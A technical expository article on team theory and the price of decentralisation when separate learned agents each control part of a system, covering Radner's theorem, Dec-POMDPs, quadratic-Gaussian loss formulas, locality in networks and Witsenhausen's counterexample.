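# Team theory and the performance lost when separate AI agents each control part of one system

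## What the question is and how the loss is measured

Team theory is the study of groups whose members all want the same outcome but know different things. It began in economics in the 1950s as a way to think about firms, and control engineers and AI researchers later took up the same problem for machines. Its basic comparison is between such a group and a single controller who knows everything the members know between them. This comparison now has a practical use. Separate learned AI agents can each run one component of a larger system, and anyone who divides a system that way would like to know beforehand how much performance will be lost.

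*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small system of this kind with four parts, each of which is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. Parts wear out at random. At each time step, the first part goes from undamaged to badly damaged with probability 0.18, and from badly damaged to failed with probability 0.13. Each part has its own agent, a neural network trained by trial and error, which does nothing, inspects or repairs at every step. Inspections cost between 3 and 8 units and correctly identify an undamaged part 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Repairs cost between 30 and 90 units. Intervening at all adds a fixed charge of 4, which gives the agents a reason to intervene at the same time. The system runs as long as a minimum number of parts work, which the researchers vary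 from one to four, and a breakdown costs three times the sum of the four repair costs.

All four agents have the same goal, a low total cost, and each observes only its own part. They form a team, which Radner (2018) defines as decision makers with common interests and beliefs who control different variables and may act on different information. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far. The information structure specifies who knows what when each decision is made. Here, each agent knows its own inspection results but not the others'.

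The centralised optimum is the best expected payoff that a single controller could reach with all the agents' information and unlimited computation. This controller would still pay for inspections and get some wrong readings, but it would see all four sets of readings. The decentralised optimum is the best expected payoff when the agents' policies are designed together but each agent acts only on its own information. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) describes this arrangement as computing policies centrally and then executing them independently.

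A smaller version shows the gap between the two. The machine has two parts and runs if at least one of them works. Each part has failed with probability one half, independently of the other, and each agent sees only its own part. A repair costs 1, and a machine that does not run costs 10.

| Rule | Expected repair cost | Expected breakdown cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller sees both parts, and repairs one of them only if both have failed | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
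| Agent 1 repairs its part whenever it has failed, agent 2 never repairs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each agent repairs its own part whenever it has failed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither agent ever repairs | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The lowest achievable cost is 0.25 with centralised control and 0.5 with decentralised control. Half of agent 1's repairs are unnecessary because part 2 was already fine, but agent 1 has no way to find that out.

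Now suppose the machine needs both parts. Each agent should then repair whatever it finds broken. A single controller would do the same, so the gap is zero. Agent 1 can count on part 2 working because agent 2 repairs every failure, so learning whether part 2 had failed would not change what agent 1 does. The gap depends on the interaction, meaning how strongly one agent's best action depends on another's action, and on how uncertain each agent is about what the other will do.

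The gap can also be very large. If there are ten parts and one is enough, with a breakdown cost of 1,000, the single controller's expected cost drops to about 0.001, while the ten agents' combined expected cost is still 0.5. So the percentage lost cannot be worked out just from the fact that a team's members see different things.

### Radner's theorem is a test for optimality

*Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) set out the basic idea of team theory. According to *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982), the idea was meant to bring the cost of information explicitly into the theory of how organisations allocate resources. The mathematics circulated in 1955 as a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955), and Radner published it in 1962. Marschak and Radner's book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, came out in 1972.

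*On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) summarises Radner's theorem as a result about static teams, in which no action affects what another agent observes. A set of policies is person-by-person optimal if no single agent can improve it by changing its own policy alone. Radner showed that, for a class of static teams with smooth, strictly convex costs, a person-by-person optimal set is also the best set overall. A designer who finds such a set can therefore stop searching for the decentralised optimum, but the theorem does not show how far that optimum lies from the centralised one. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) also credits Radner with "foundational optimality conditions". Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, called conditions of this sort "of mild interest only" and saw more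 promise in varying and comparing information structures.

Team theory gives numerical results for particular models. For teams with quadratic costs and Gaussian (bell-curve) uncertainty, *Static LQG Teams with Countably Infinite Players*, by Mahajan, Martins and Yüksel, gives the exact optimal cost as a formula in the particular team's cost coefficients and correlations. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, work out exact payoffs for a resource manager and a set of enterprises under four information structures, from no communication to complete communication. In their model, a single exchange of prices and demands does nearly as well as complete communication once there are many enterprises. *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020) gives a numerical bound on the "loss due to decentralization" for teams whose reward depends on how well they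 predict a hidden state. Arrow's example is a very simple team problem in which each manager knows the supply of one resource and must decide how much of it to put into a joint product. Even there, he found that one can compute the team's performance numerically in any given case, but that "no simply interpretable general formula seems available".

### The model for teams that act over time

The two-part example involves a single decision. The maintenance agents act again and again, and the standard model for that is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of

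- agents $m = 1, \dots, M$;
- states $s$ of the world, with a probability distribution $\rho_0$ over the starting state;
- a set of actions $A_m$ for each agent, where $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_M)$ is the joint action;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ for the next state;
- observation probabilities $O(o_1, \dots, o_M \mid s', \mathbf{a})$, where agent $m$ receives only $o_m$;
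- one reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the whole team, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

With three conditions per part, the maintenance system has $3^4 = 81$ states, and with three actions per agent it has 81 joint actions. The team's expected payoff is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s^t, \mathbf{a}^t)\right].$$

The single-controller version of the problem has the same states, transitions, observations and reward, and differs only in the inputs of the policy. A single controller chooses the joint action from the joint history, $\mathbf{a}^t = \pi(h_1^t, \dots, h_M^t)$, where $h_m^t$ is everything agent $m$ has observed and done up to time $t$. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent chooses its own action from its own history, $a_m^t = \pi_m(h_m^t)$. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman,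 2000) notes that with one agent the model reduces to the ordinary partially observable problem.

*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* illustrates the difference another way, by treating the team as one rational person with imperfect recall. The person decides about part 1, forgets everything about it, turns to part 2, and so on. The person keeps the same goals and beliefs throughout but never has all the facts in mind at once.

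### Splitting the shortfall

Four payoffs are enough for the accounting. Write $J_C$ for the centralised optimum and $J_D$ for the decentralised optimum. Let $J_L$ be what the learned policies achieve when the agents train together on the shared payoff, and $J_A$ what the system achieves as somebody actually deploys it, perhaps with agents from several builders. Then

$$J_C - J_A = (J_C - J_D) + (J_D - J_L) + (J_L - J_A).$$

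The terms on the right are, in order, the information loss, the learning loss and the design mismatch. The information loss is the performance the team loses because its members cannot pool what they know. The learning loss is the difference in performance between the best divided policies and the ones that training found. The design mismatch is the further loss when the agents were built on wrong assumptions about each other or for different goals.

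All three losses can occur in the two-part machine. If the agents train together and both learn to repair every failure, the cost is 1 instead of 0.25. A third of the extra 0.75 is information loss, and the rest is learning loss. If instead two firms supply one agent each, and each firm assumes that the other's agent does the repairs, neither agent repairs anything. The expected cost is then 2.5, and design mismatch accounts for 2 of the 2.25 units of shortfall. Sharing the inspection results in real time is the obvious remedy for information loss. The two firms could have avoided most of their loss by agreeing before delivery on which agent would do the repairs.

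Classical team theory is about the information loss. It compares the best performance achievable under different information structures. Groves and Radner picture a systems engineer with a set of computers and limited communication channels, and treat each manager as "a computer to be programmed" for the good of the whole. They assume that the engineer finds the best program for each information structure, and they leave aside what would induce a real manager to follow it.

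Published measurements rarely separate the terms this cleanly. Bhustali and colleagues report a "price of decentralization", the percentage by which a divided policy's cost exceeds that of the optimal central policy. They say this gap can come both from the restrictions on information and control and from errors of the learning algorithm, so it combines information loss and learning loss.

The reference point is also uncertain. Where one working part out of four is enough, their planning software could only place the centralised optimum between expected costs of about 43.67 and 51.82. In simulation, the best central policy they found costs 50.41 and the best divided policy 53.58. The gap is 6.3 per cent measured from 50.41, but it would be nearly 23 per cent measured from the lower bound. Where all four parts must work, one divided policy cost less than the central reference, at 746.64 against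 747.54. That difference is within sampling error, and picking the best of many training runs may have made the divided policy look slightly better than it is.

### Why information loss is a floor

A single controller can always imitate a divided team by basing each action only on what the agent in charge of that action would have known. Every divided policy is therefore available to the single controller, so $J_C \geq J_D$. Arrow uses the term "informational feasibility" for the restriction on the team that a decision cannot depend on more information than its maker has.

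Now take any set of trained agents. Their networks may be as large as one likes, and they may have trained for years on pooled data, under a central trainer with access to everything. As long as each agent's action at run time depends only on that agent's own history, the trained agents amount to one particular choice of $(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M)$. The decentralised optimum is the maximum over all such choices, so $J_A \leq J_D$, and it follows that

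$$J_C - J_A \geq J_C - J_D.$$

Better training can reduce the learning loss to zero, but the total shortfall cannot fall below the information loss. This limit is the same whether a person, a solver or a learning algorithm produced the policies.

Shared randomness does not change this. Agents may have common information, which all of them know at a given time. If it includes a random seed, they can use the seed to switch between joint policies together. Their expected payoff is then an average over divided policies, so it cannot exceed the payoff of the best one.

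The floor is measured from the centralised optimum. A real central controller usually falls short of that optimum too, so replacing the four agents with one may improve performance by less than the information loss, or even make it worse.

### When the floor does not apply

The argument assumes that the agents use only the information the model gives them. In the maintenance system, no agent's repair changes what another agent observes. But if every agent could also see the running bill, agent 2 could tell from the fixed charge that another agent had just intervened. A shared log file, or a vibration sensor mounted too close to the neighbouring part, might also reveal a repair. Gupta and colleagues would call such a team dynamic, because one agent's action affects another's information. Agents can also use such a channel for signalling, which means choosing an action partly to convey information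 to another agent. Learned agents that do this can beat the model's decentralised optimum, because their policies are outside the set over which the modeller took the maximum. They still cannot beat the decentralised optimum for the information they actually have, so the minimum loss has to be recomputed for that richer information structure.

If the payoff is wrong, the computed information loss is for a different problem, and the true loss may be larger or smaller. This happens, for example, if the modeller charges three times the repair price for a breakdown when the true damage is half that charge. A wrong payoff is easy to confuse with agents pursuing their own goals. Standard team theory assumes there are no such conflicts, although Groves, writing on incentives, observed that employees far down a large organisation might well pursue objectives different from the organisation's. Agents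 with private goals still act on their own histories, so the floor holds for them too if they are scored by the true team payoff. Their private goals add design mismatch on top of that floor.

The prior matters in the same way, because both optima are expectations under assumed probabilities. If the first part wears out at a rate of 0.10 per step but the model assumes 0.18, a real team may well run at a lower cost than the model's "optimum" without contradicting the theory. Recomputing both optima with the right rate makes them valid lower bounds again. The problem is harder to fix when the agents' designers disagree about the rate. Varaiya calls the common prior "crucial for the theory" and adds that one cannot even formulate questions about differing expectations within the theory.

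## How much is lost when agents see different things

The information loss has an exact formula, based on Radner's theorem, when the team is static, the payoff is quadratic in the actions, and the uncertainty is Gaussian. Few teams meet all three conditions, but the formula needs only two numbers, and an engineer can estimate both at least roughly in a real system.

### Why checking one agent at a time is enough

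Suppose agent $i$ observes $y_i$ and chooses an action $a_i$, and the team's payoff $u(a, \omega)$ depends on the joint action $a$ and the state of the world $\omega$. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, restates Radner's theorem with these assumptions:

- in almost every state, the payoff is differentiable and concave in the joint action;
- the best expected payoff is finite;
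- the expected payoff of the policies under test is finite, and stays finite if each agent's policy changes by a small enough amount.

A payoff is concave if its value halfway between any two joint actions is at least the average of its values at those two actions, so the payoff surface has no separate peaks. Under these assumptions, any person-by-person optimal set of policies is optimal for the whole team. If the payoff is strictly concave, there is only one such set.

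The proof is short. Take policies $\pi$ that no agent can improve alone, and let $\pi'$ be any other set. Write $h_i = \pi'_i(y_i) - \pi_i(y_i)$ for the change in agent $i$'s action. A differentiable concave function never rises above its tangent, so

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \le \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[h_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial a_i}\right],$$

with the derivatives taken at $\pi$. Each term in the sum is the rate at which the expected payoff changes when agent $i$ alone starts to move towards its new policy. That rate cannot be positive, because otherwise agent $i$ could improve the payoff by itself. So the whole sum is at most zero, and $\pi'$ is no better than $\pi$. Mahajan and colleagues set out the same argument for costs, and they show that it breaks down for a team with infinitely many agents and an average cost per agent. One agent's change usually makes no difference to such an average,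 so even very bad policies can pass the test.

Even if a team's payoff is strictly concave, the team can get stuck below its best result when the payoff is not differentiable. Suppose two agents each control one machine on a production line, the machines run at speeds $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the slower one limits the output. The payoff is $2\min(a_1, a_2) - (a_1^2 + a_2^2)/2$, which is strictly concave but has a kink where the speeds are equal. If both machines stand still, the payoff is 0, and neither agent can raise it by speeding up alone. If both run at speed 1, the payoff is 1. The team can get stuck at zero because the gain from speeding up together is not the sum of the gains from speeding up separately.

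The proof also assumes that the team is static, because it compares the two sets of policies on the same observations. If agent 1's action changes what agent 2 sees, changing agent 1's policy also changes agent 2's observations. Ho and Chu (1972) point out in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* that the expected payoff may then not be concave in the policies, even though it is quadratic in the actions. The standard example is Witsenhausen's problem, a small dynamic team whose best policies are not linear.

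### Why the best policies are linear

Now let the payoff be $2\theta^\top a - a^\top Q a$. Here $\theta_i$ measures how much agent $i$'s action is currently worth, and $Q$ is a fixed positive definite matrix whose off-diagonal entries describe how the actions interact. Setting each agent's derivative to zero, given what that agent sees, gives one condition per agent:

$$\sum_j Q_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}[a_j \mid y_i] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_i \mid y_i].$$

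Agent $i$ has to predict the others' actions as well as its own $\theta_i$. This is hard in general, because the others' policies are unknown functions, and they depend in turn on agent $i$'s policy.

The best policies are easy to find when the variables are jointly Gaussian. The best prediction of one such variable from another is a linear function, so if all the other agents use linear policies, agent $i$'s best reply is linear too. Ho and Chu therefore try linear policies and match the coefficients, which gives a system of linear equations with exactly one solution. No agent can improve on that solution by changing only its own policy, so by Radner's theorem no other policies of any kind, including large neural networks, can give a higher expected payoff.

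### Two agents with one power supply

Take two servers that draw on the same power supply. Let $m_i$ be how busy server $i$ is compared with its average, and let $a_i$ be how far its agent turns the speed up or down from the normal setting. The payoff is

$$2m_1a_1 + 2m_2a_2 - a_1^2 - a_2^2 - 2q\,a_1a_2.$$

Speed is worth more where there is more work, and the squared terms penalize large adjustments disproportionately. The last term describes the interaction between the servers. If $q$ is positive, extra speed at one server reduces the benefit of extra speed at the other. If $q$ is negative, the two settings work better when they move together. The payoff is strictly concave when $q$ is between −1 and 1. The loads $m_1$ and $m_2$ are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$, and agent $i$ sees only $m_i$.

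A single controller sees both loads and solves

$$a_1 + q a_2 = m_1, \qquad q a_1 + a_2 = m_2.$$

The solution is $a_1 = (m_1 - q m_2)/(1-q^2)$, and the same with the indices swapped for $a_2$. At this point the quadratic terms use up exactly half of the linear ones, so the payoff is $m_1a_1 + m_2a_2$. Taking expectations gives the centralised optimum:

$$J_C = \frac{2(1-qr)}{1-q^2}.$$

For the divided team, try $a_i = b\,m_i$. Agent 1's best guess of $m_2$ is $r m_1$, so its condition is $b m_1 + q b r m_1 = m_1$. Hence $b = 1/(1+qr)$, and the decentralised optimum is

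$$J_D = \mathbb{E}[m_1a_1 + m_2a_2] = 2b = \frac{2}{1+qr}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives the share of the payoff that the team loses:

$$1 - \frac{J_D}{J_C} = \frac{q^2(1-r^2)}{1-q^2r^2}.$$

| Interaction $q$ | Correlation $r$ | Centralised optimum | Decentralised optimum | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10.53 | 2.00 | 81% |
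| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.47 | 1.38 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 45% |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 19.05 | 10.53 | 45% |

The 81 per cent is lost because the separate agents cannot safely move much power between the servers. Suppose $q = 0.9$, server 1 is busy ($m_1 = 1$) and server 2 is quiet ($m_2 = -1$). A single controller sets the speeds to 10 and −10, which hardly changes the total draw, and earns 20. The separate agents choose 1 and −1 and earn 3.8. Agent 1 cannot safely choose 10 because server 2 might also be busy, in which case agent 2 would choose 10 too and together they would overload the supply.

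The loss is zero if $q = 0$, because then neither agent's best action depends on what the other does. It is also zero if $r$ is 1 or −1, because then each agent can work out the other's load from its own. But correlation has to be very high before it helps much. With $q = 0.9$, even $r = 0.99$ leaves a loss of about 8 per cent. The formula stays the same if one load varies more than the other.

The team does badly here if each agent estimates the load it cannot see and applies the single controller's rule to that estimate. Gattami's *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling* mentions that people once believed this was optimal for teams. In the example, each agent would set $a_i = m_i(1-qr)/(1-q^2)$. With $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0$, the team then earns 1.78 instead of 2. With $q = 0.9$ and $r = 0$, it earns −34.3, far worse than leaving both servers at their normal speed. Under the single controller's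 rule, agent 1 reacts strongly to $m_1$ because agent 2 is supposed to make room for it, but agent 2 does not, because it never sees $m_1$.

A developer might train one central policy and then use least squares to fit each local agent to imitate its part of that policy from local observations. In the example, the fitted agents would follow this bad rule, so even the best possible local imitation of an optimal controller can perform poorly in a team.

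### What an observation is worth to a team

Marschak and Radner valued information by how much it adds to the team's best expected payoff. *Quadratic Teams, Information Economics, and Aggregate Planning Decisions* (Kriebel, 1968) recommended their framework for evaluating information inside organisations and applied it to production planning. In the two-server example, a team that sees nothing leaves both speeds at normal and earns 0, so the percentages in the table are shares of what information can add. If the servers also earned a fixed 100 whatever the agents did, losing 81 per cent of the 10.53 would reduce the total payoff by less than 8 per cent.

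If only agent 1 sees its load, the team earns 1. Letting agent 2 see its own load as well adds

$$\frac{2}{1+qr} - 1 = \frac{1-qr}{1+qr}.$$

With $r = 0.9$, this second sensor is worth 0.10 when $q = 0.9$ and 9.5 when $q = -0.9$. A sensor's value therefore depends on what the other agents already see and on how the actions interact.

The same calculation applies to communication links. If agent 2 sends its load to agent 1 but receives nothing back, agent 2 can react more strongly to its own load because it knows that agent 1 will adjust. With independent loads, the best policies are $a_2 = m_2/(1-q^2)$ and $a_1 = m_1 - q a_2$. At $q = 0.9$ the team earns 6.26, halfway between 2 and 10.53. For general $r$, the one-way link recovers a share $(1-qr)/2$ of the loss, which is about 10 per cent when $q = r = 0.9$ but about 90 per cent when $q = -0.9$ and $r = 0.9$.

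So far each agent has seen its own fact exactly. If both actions depend on one common fact that the agents can only measure with error, the team can lose performance even at $q = 0$, because two readings give a better estimate than one. Ui discusses Crémer's 1990 comparison, for such a case, between giving both agents the same noisy reading and giving each an independent one. The table uses Ui's formula with a variance of 1 for both the common fact and the sensor noise.

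| Interaction $q$ | Both get the same reading | Each gets its own reading | Both get both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Crémer showed that agents do better with the same reading when their actions reinforce each other, and with independent readings when their actions substitute for each other. If two actions have to match, the agents do better when they both make the same mistake. If the actions draw on a shared capacity, independent mistakes partly cancel in the total. Ui adds that Prat later reached the same conclusion without assuming quadratic payoffs or Gaussian signals.

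More information can never lower a team's optimum, because the agents can always ignore it. Ui stresses that this depends on the agents sharing a goal and can fail when their goals differ.

### Many agents and one shared capacity

Let $n$ agents each interact with every other agent with the same strength $q$, and let their loads be independent. No agent can then predict anything about the others, so each sets $a_i = m_i$ and the team earns $n$. The single controller earns

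$$\frac{n-1}{1-q} + \frac{1}{1+(n-1)q}.$$

The team therefore keeps the share

$$\frac{(1-q)(1+(n-1)q)}{1+(n-2)q}$$

and loses the rest, which simplifies to $(n-1)q^2/(1+(n-2)q)$. With two agents that is $q^2$. For positive $q$ it rises towards $q$ as the team grows.

| Interaction $q$ | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 49.5% | 50% |
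| 0.9 | 81% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

*A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* derives an equivalent formula for agents that share a resource and traces it to an example in Marschak and Radner's book. The derivation assumes that the loads are independent with mean zero and equal variance, but they need not be Gaussian. Each agent's own cost has curvature $k$, and a penalty of strength $\gamma$ applies to the square of the total, so $q = \gamma/(k+\gamma)$ in the notation used here.

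Surprisingly, even weak interactions can matter when many components share a supply. If two components tested together show a loss of 1 per cent, the loss is nine times as large with a hundred such components on the same supply. A designer who tested only two might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the coupling does not matter.

The single controller's advantage comes from small corrections. With 100 agents and $q = 0.5$, its rule is $a_i = 2m_i - 0.02\,S$, where $S$ is the sum of all the loads. The first term typically has size 2 and the correction has size 0.2. If the agents use $a_i = 2m_i$ without the correction, they earn nothing, because their random total occasionally puts a heavy strain on the shared supply. Since every agent needs the same number $S$, broadcasting it would recover the whole loss. This fits Groves and Radner's result on a single exchange of prices and demands.

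When the loads are independent, the sign of $q$ makes no difference to the share lost with two agents, but it does in larger teams. With ten agents, the share lost is 5 per cent at $q = 0.1$ and 45 per cent at $q = -0.1$, where the actions need to match. In the second case, the single controller earns most of its payoff by moving all ten actions together in response to the sum of the loads, which no separate agent can see. The payoff is concave only for $q$ above $-1/(n-1)$, and the share lost approaches 100 per cent as $q$ approaches that limit.

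### Why nearby information is often enough in a network

In many systems each component interacts directly with only a few neighbours. Suppose the servers stand in a long row and each one interacts only with the two next to it, with $q = 0.4$. If server 5 slows down, server 4 should speed up a little, and server 3 should then slow down by even less. Away from the ends of the row, the single controller's rule is

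$$a_i = 1.67\left(m_i - \tfrac12(m_{i-1}+m_{i+1}) + \tfrac14(m_{i-2}+m_{i+2}) - \dots\right).$$

The weight halves with each step. Now suppose the loads are independent and each agent sees those up to $k$ places away. The equations then separate into one small system for each load, covering only the agents who can see it. The losses are as follows.

| How far each agent sees | Share lost |
|---|---|
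| Own load only | 40% |
| One place each way | 12% |
| Two places | 3% |
| Three places | 0.8% |

Each extra step cuts the loss to roughly a quarter, because the loss depends on the square of the weights that the agent is missing.

A similar result holds for any network in which each component has at most $d$ neighbours and $|q|d < 1$. Write $Q = I + qA$, where $A$ has a 1 for each pair of neighbours. Then

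$$Q^{-1} = I - qA + q^2A^2 - q^3A^3 + \dots,$$

and $A^k$ only connects components that are at most $k$ steps apart. The weight of a fact $s$ steps away therefore contains no term before $q^sA^s$, and it cannot exceed $(|q|d)^s/(1-|q|d)$. In the row of servers this gives a decline of at least 20 per cent per step, which is cautious, since the true decline is 50 per cent.

*A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* proves an exact version for a continuous line. The actions there do not interact, but the best action at each point is a weighted average of conditions along the line, and the weights fall off over a distance $\ell_c$. Conditions at nearby points resemble each other, with a correlation that falls off over a distance $\ell_s$. An agent that sees everything within distance $x$ loses the share

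$$\frac{\ell_c}{\ell_c + 2\ell_s}\, e^{-2x/\ell_c}.$$

If the distances $\ell_s$ and $\ell_c$ are equal, an agent that sees only its own point loses a third, and one that sees that distance in each direction loses 4.5 per cent. A longer $\ell_s$ reduces the loss because the agent can infer more about its surroundings from its own reading, but a longer $\ell_c$ increases it because remote conditions matter more to the agent's decision.

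The same paper cites two earlier lines of work on decisions made from local information. Rusmevichientong and Van Roy studied large teams in which each agent knows the costs only within a certain distance, and compared them with central control. Gamarnik, Goldberg and Weber studied networks with random payoffs and linked near-optimal local decisions to correlation decay, which means that distant parts of the network have little influence on each other.

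This can fail in two obvious ways. First, a shared budget or power line makes every component a neighbour of every other, however far apart they are. Second, even in a row of servers, strong coupling can carry influence a long way. The payoff there is concave only for $q$ below 0.5. At $q = 0.49$ the weights shrink by only about 18 per cent per step, and agents that see only their own load lose 80 per cent.

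### Where to look for losses in a real system

These results predict large losses when components can replace each other, draw on the same capacity or have to match, and only one component knows the facts behind those decisions. Large losses are likely, for example, when two agents assign jobs to the same pool of machines and each knows only its own queue. They are less likely when agents serve separate customers or all read the same up-to-date dashboard. The four-part maintenance simulation is at least consistent with this prediction, since it showed a gap when any one working part was enough but no clear gap when all four had to work.

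Parts that all have to work are strong complements, but as in the two-part machine, that alone causes no loss. Seeing different things causes a loss only if the best action for one component depends on the facts at another. With a good central controller or simulator, one can test this by changing the observations from component 2 and checking whether the controller's action for component 1 changes. If it never does, separate agents can copy the controller exactly, and the information loss is zero whether or not the payoff is concave.

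To estimate $q$, an engineer can start from settings that are close to the best for current conditions and disturb them. Let $D_1$ be the drop in payoff from a step by agent 1 alone, $D_2$ the drop from a step by agent 2 alone, and $D_{12}$ the drop when both take those steps together. Then

$$q = \frac{D_{12} - D_1 - D_2}{2\sqrt{D_1D_2}}.$$

If either step alone lowers performance by 10 and both together lower it by 30, then $q = 0.5$. If both together lower it by only 10, then $q = -0.5$. The starting point will rarely be exactly optimal, so averaging over steps up and steps down is better. Small steps produce drops that are small compared with ordinary fluctuations, so measuring them probably requires a simulator or many repetitions.

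To estimate $r$, the engineer needs a record of the facts that each agent acts on. $r$ is the correlation between the parts of those facts that neither agent could forecast from what they both know, and the loss formula applies only to those parts. The plain correlation can mislead because it also includes patterns that both agents can predict. For example, two servers may both be busy every afternoon, but if both agents have a clock, they already allow for that and lose no performance because of it. If this daily pattern accounts for most of the variation, the loss will be a small share of the total even if the unpredictable parts are independent.

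Real payoffs are not quadratic, but a smooth payoff is roughly quadratic near its peak, so the formula is most reliable for small adjustments around a good operating point. It is of little use for a system that regularly hits hard limits, such as a full queue or a tripped circuit breaker.

### What goes wrong without concavity

Without concavity, a set of policies can pass the one-agent-at-a-time test and still be bad. Consider the two-part machine from the previous section, but suppose that repairing part 2 costs 3 instead of 1. Either part is still enough to keep the machine running, and a breakdown still costs 10. If agent 2 repairs its part whenever it fails and agent 1 never repairs, the expected cost is 1.5. Agent 1 would waste money by repairing. Agent 2 would also do worse by stopping, because when its part has failed there is an even chance that part 1 has failed too, so the expected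 breakdown cost is 5, compared with 3 for a repair. If the agents swapped roles, however, the expected cost would be only 0.5.

Neither agent could detect the mistake from its own records, because each agent's policy is the best reply to the other's. The better policies use exactly the same observations, so a gap of this kind is not information loss. An engineer who compared this team with a central controller and blamed the whole difference on missing information would buy sensors or links that the team does not need.

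Strong interaction has the same effect in the quadratic example. If $q$ is above 1 and the loads are independent, $a_i = m_i$ still passes the test, and the team earns 2. But the team could earn more by pushing one server up and the other down by the same amount, and larger pushes would earn even more. In practice, some physical limit would stop it, and the best arrangement would be for one server to do most of the work. The formula for the lost share is meaningless when $q$ is above 1.

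On/off decisions such as repairs are never concave in the sense that Radner's theorem needs, because there is nothing halfway between repairing and not repairing. *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions* (2012) gives sufficient conditions to use in place of concavity. They can be checked in polynomial time and are based on ideas such as submodularity, which for a payoff means that switching on one more decision adds less when more of the others are already on. The paper also extends the test from single agents to groups of $m$ agents that revise their decisions jointly. In the two-part machine, both agents revising together would find the swap at once. Forty agents form 780 pairs to check, and a team that passes every check may still need three agents to change together before anything improves.

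## When one agent's action changes what another agent sees

The formulas in the previous section apply only to static teams, but many real teams are dynamic. If one agent empties a queue, for example, the next agent sees a shorter queue. The agents can then signal to each other even if nobody has given them a way to send messages.

In the two-part machine, one working part is enough, a repair costs 1 and a breakdown costs 10. Suppose agent 1 acts first and can order an inspection of its own part for 0.1, and agent 2 can see whether an inspector came. Agent 1 learns nothing from the inspection, because it already knows the condition of its part, but the agents can use the inspection as a signal. Agent 1 orders one whenever its part has failed, and never repairs anything. Agent 2 repairs its own part only if that part has failed and an inspector came. The expected cost is 0.05 for inspections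 and 0.25 for repairs, or 0.30 in total. The team's lowest expected cost without the signal was 0.5, and a single controller's would be 0.25.

Neither agent can bring about the new arrangement alone. Suppose they start from the old one, in which agent 1 repairs every failure and agent 2 does nothing. Agent 1 would waste money by ordering inspections that agent 2 ignores, and agent 2 can't react to inspections until agent 1 orders them.

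### Witsenhausen's problem

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a very small example of a dynamic team that challenged the standard theory. Two agents, which he called controllers, adjust a single number, the state, with the shared goal of bringing it to zero.

1. The state starts at $X_0$, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Agent 1 sees $X_0$ exactly and adds $U_1$, so the state becomes $X_1 = X_0 + U_1$. This costs $k^2U_1^2$.
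3. Agent 2 sees only $Y = X_1 + N$, where $N$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1.
4. Agent 2 subtracts $U_2$ at no charge. Whatever is left costs its square, $(X_1 - U_2)^2$.

The team minimises the expected total,

$$J = k^2\,\mathbb{E}[U_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[(X_1 - U_2)^2].$$

One agent knows the state exactly but is penalized for moving it, while the other can move it without penalty but has a poor sensor. Researchers usually compare methods at $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$.

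A single controller with both agents' information achieves zero cost by leaving the state unchanged at the first step, remembering $X_0$, and subtracting it at the second step. Zhu and Başar (2026) prove in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the centralised cost is also zero for longer chains of agents, provided that the cost function includes only effort and the final error.

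### Why linear rules are no longer safe

The state changes by addition, the uncertainty is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. In a static team, that would be enough to make linear policies optimal. Suppose agent 1 does use a linear rule and scales the state to $X_1 = aX_0$. Agent 2's best estimate of $X_1$ is then also linear, and the total cost is

$$J(a) = k^2\sigma^2(1-a)^2 + \frac{a^2\sigma^2}{1+a^2\sigma^2}.$$

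At the standard parameters, the cost is lowest at $a \approx 0.958$ and $a \approx 0.042$, and it equals exactly 0.96 at both. At the higher value, agent 1 leaves the state almost unchanged, and nearly all the cost comes from agent 2's remaining error. At the lower value, agent 1 cancels almost the whole state itself, which accounts for 0.918 of the cost. Values between these two are worse, with $a = 0.5$ giving a cost of 1.11.

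The cost function here has two separate local minima, so it is not convex. They arise because agent 1's rule also determines how hard agent 2's task is. Agent 2's error grows as $X_1$ becomes more spread out, but it levels off at 1 because agent 2 can always use its sensor reading as its estimate. Beyond that point, agent 1 can let the state vary more without increasing agent 2's error.

Both linear solutions are person-by-person optimal, even against nonlinear alternatives, because here too each agent's best reply to a linear rule is linear. In a static team with these costs, person-by-person optimality would be enough to prove a solution optimal for the whole team.

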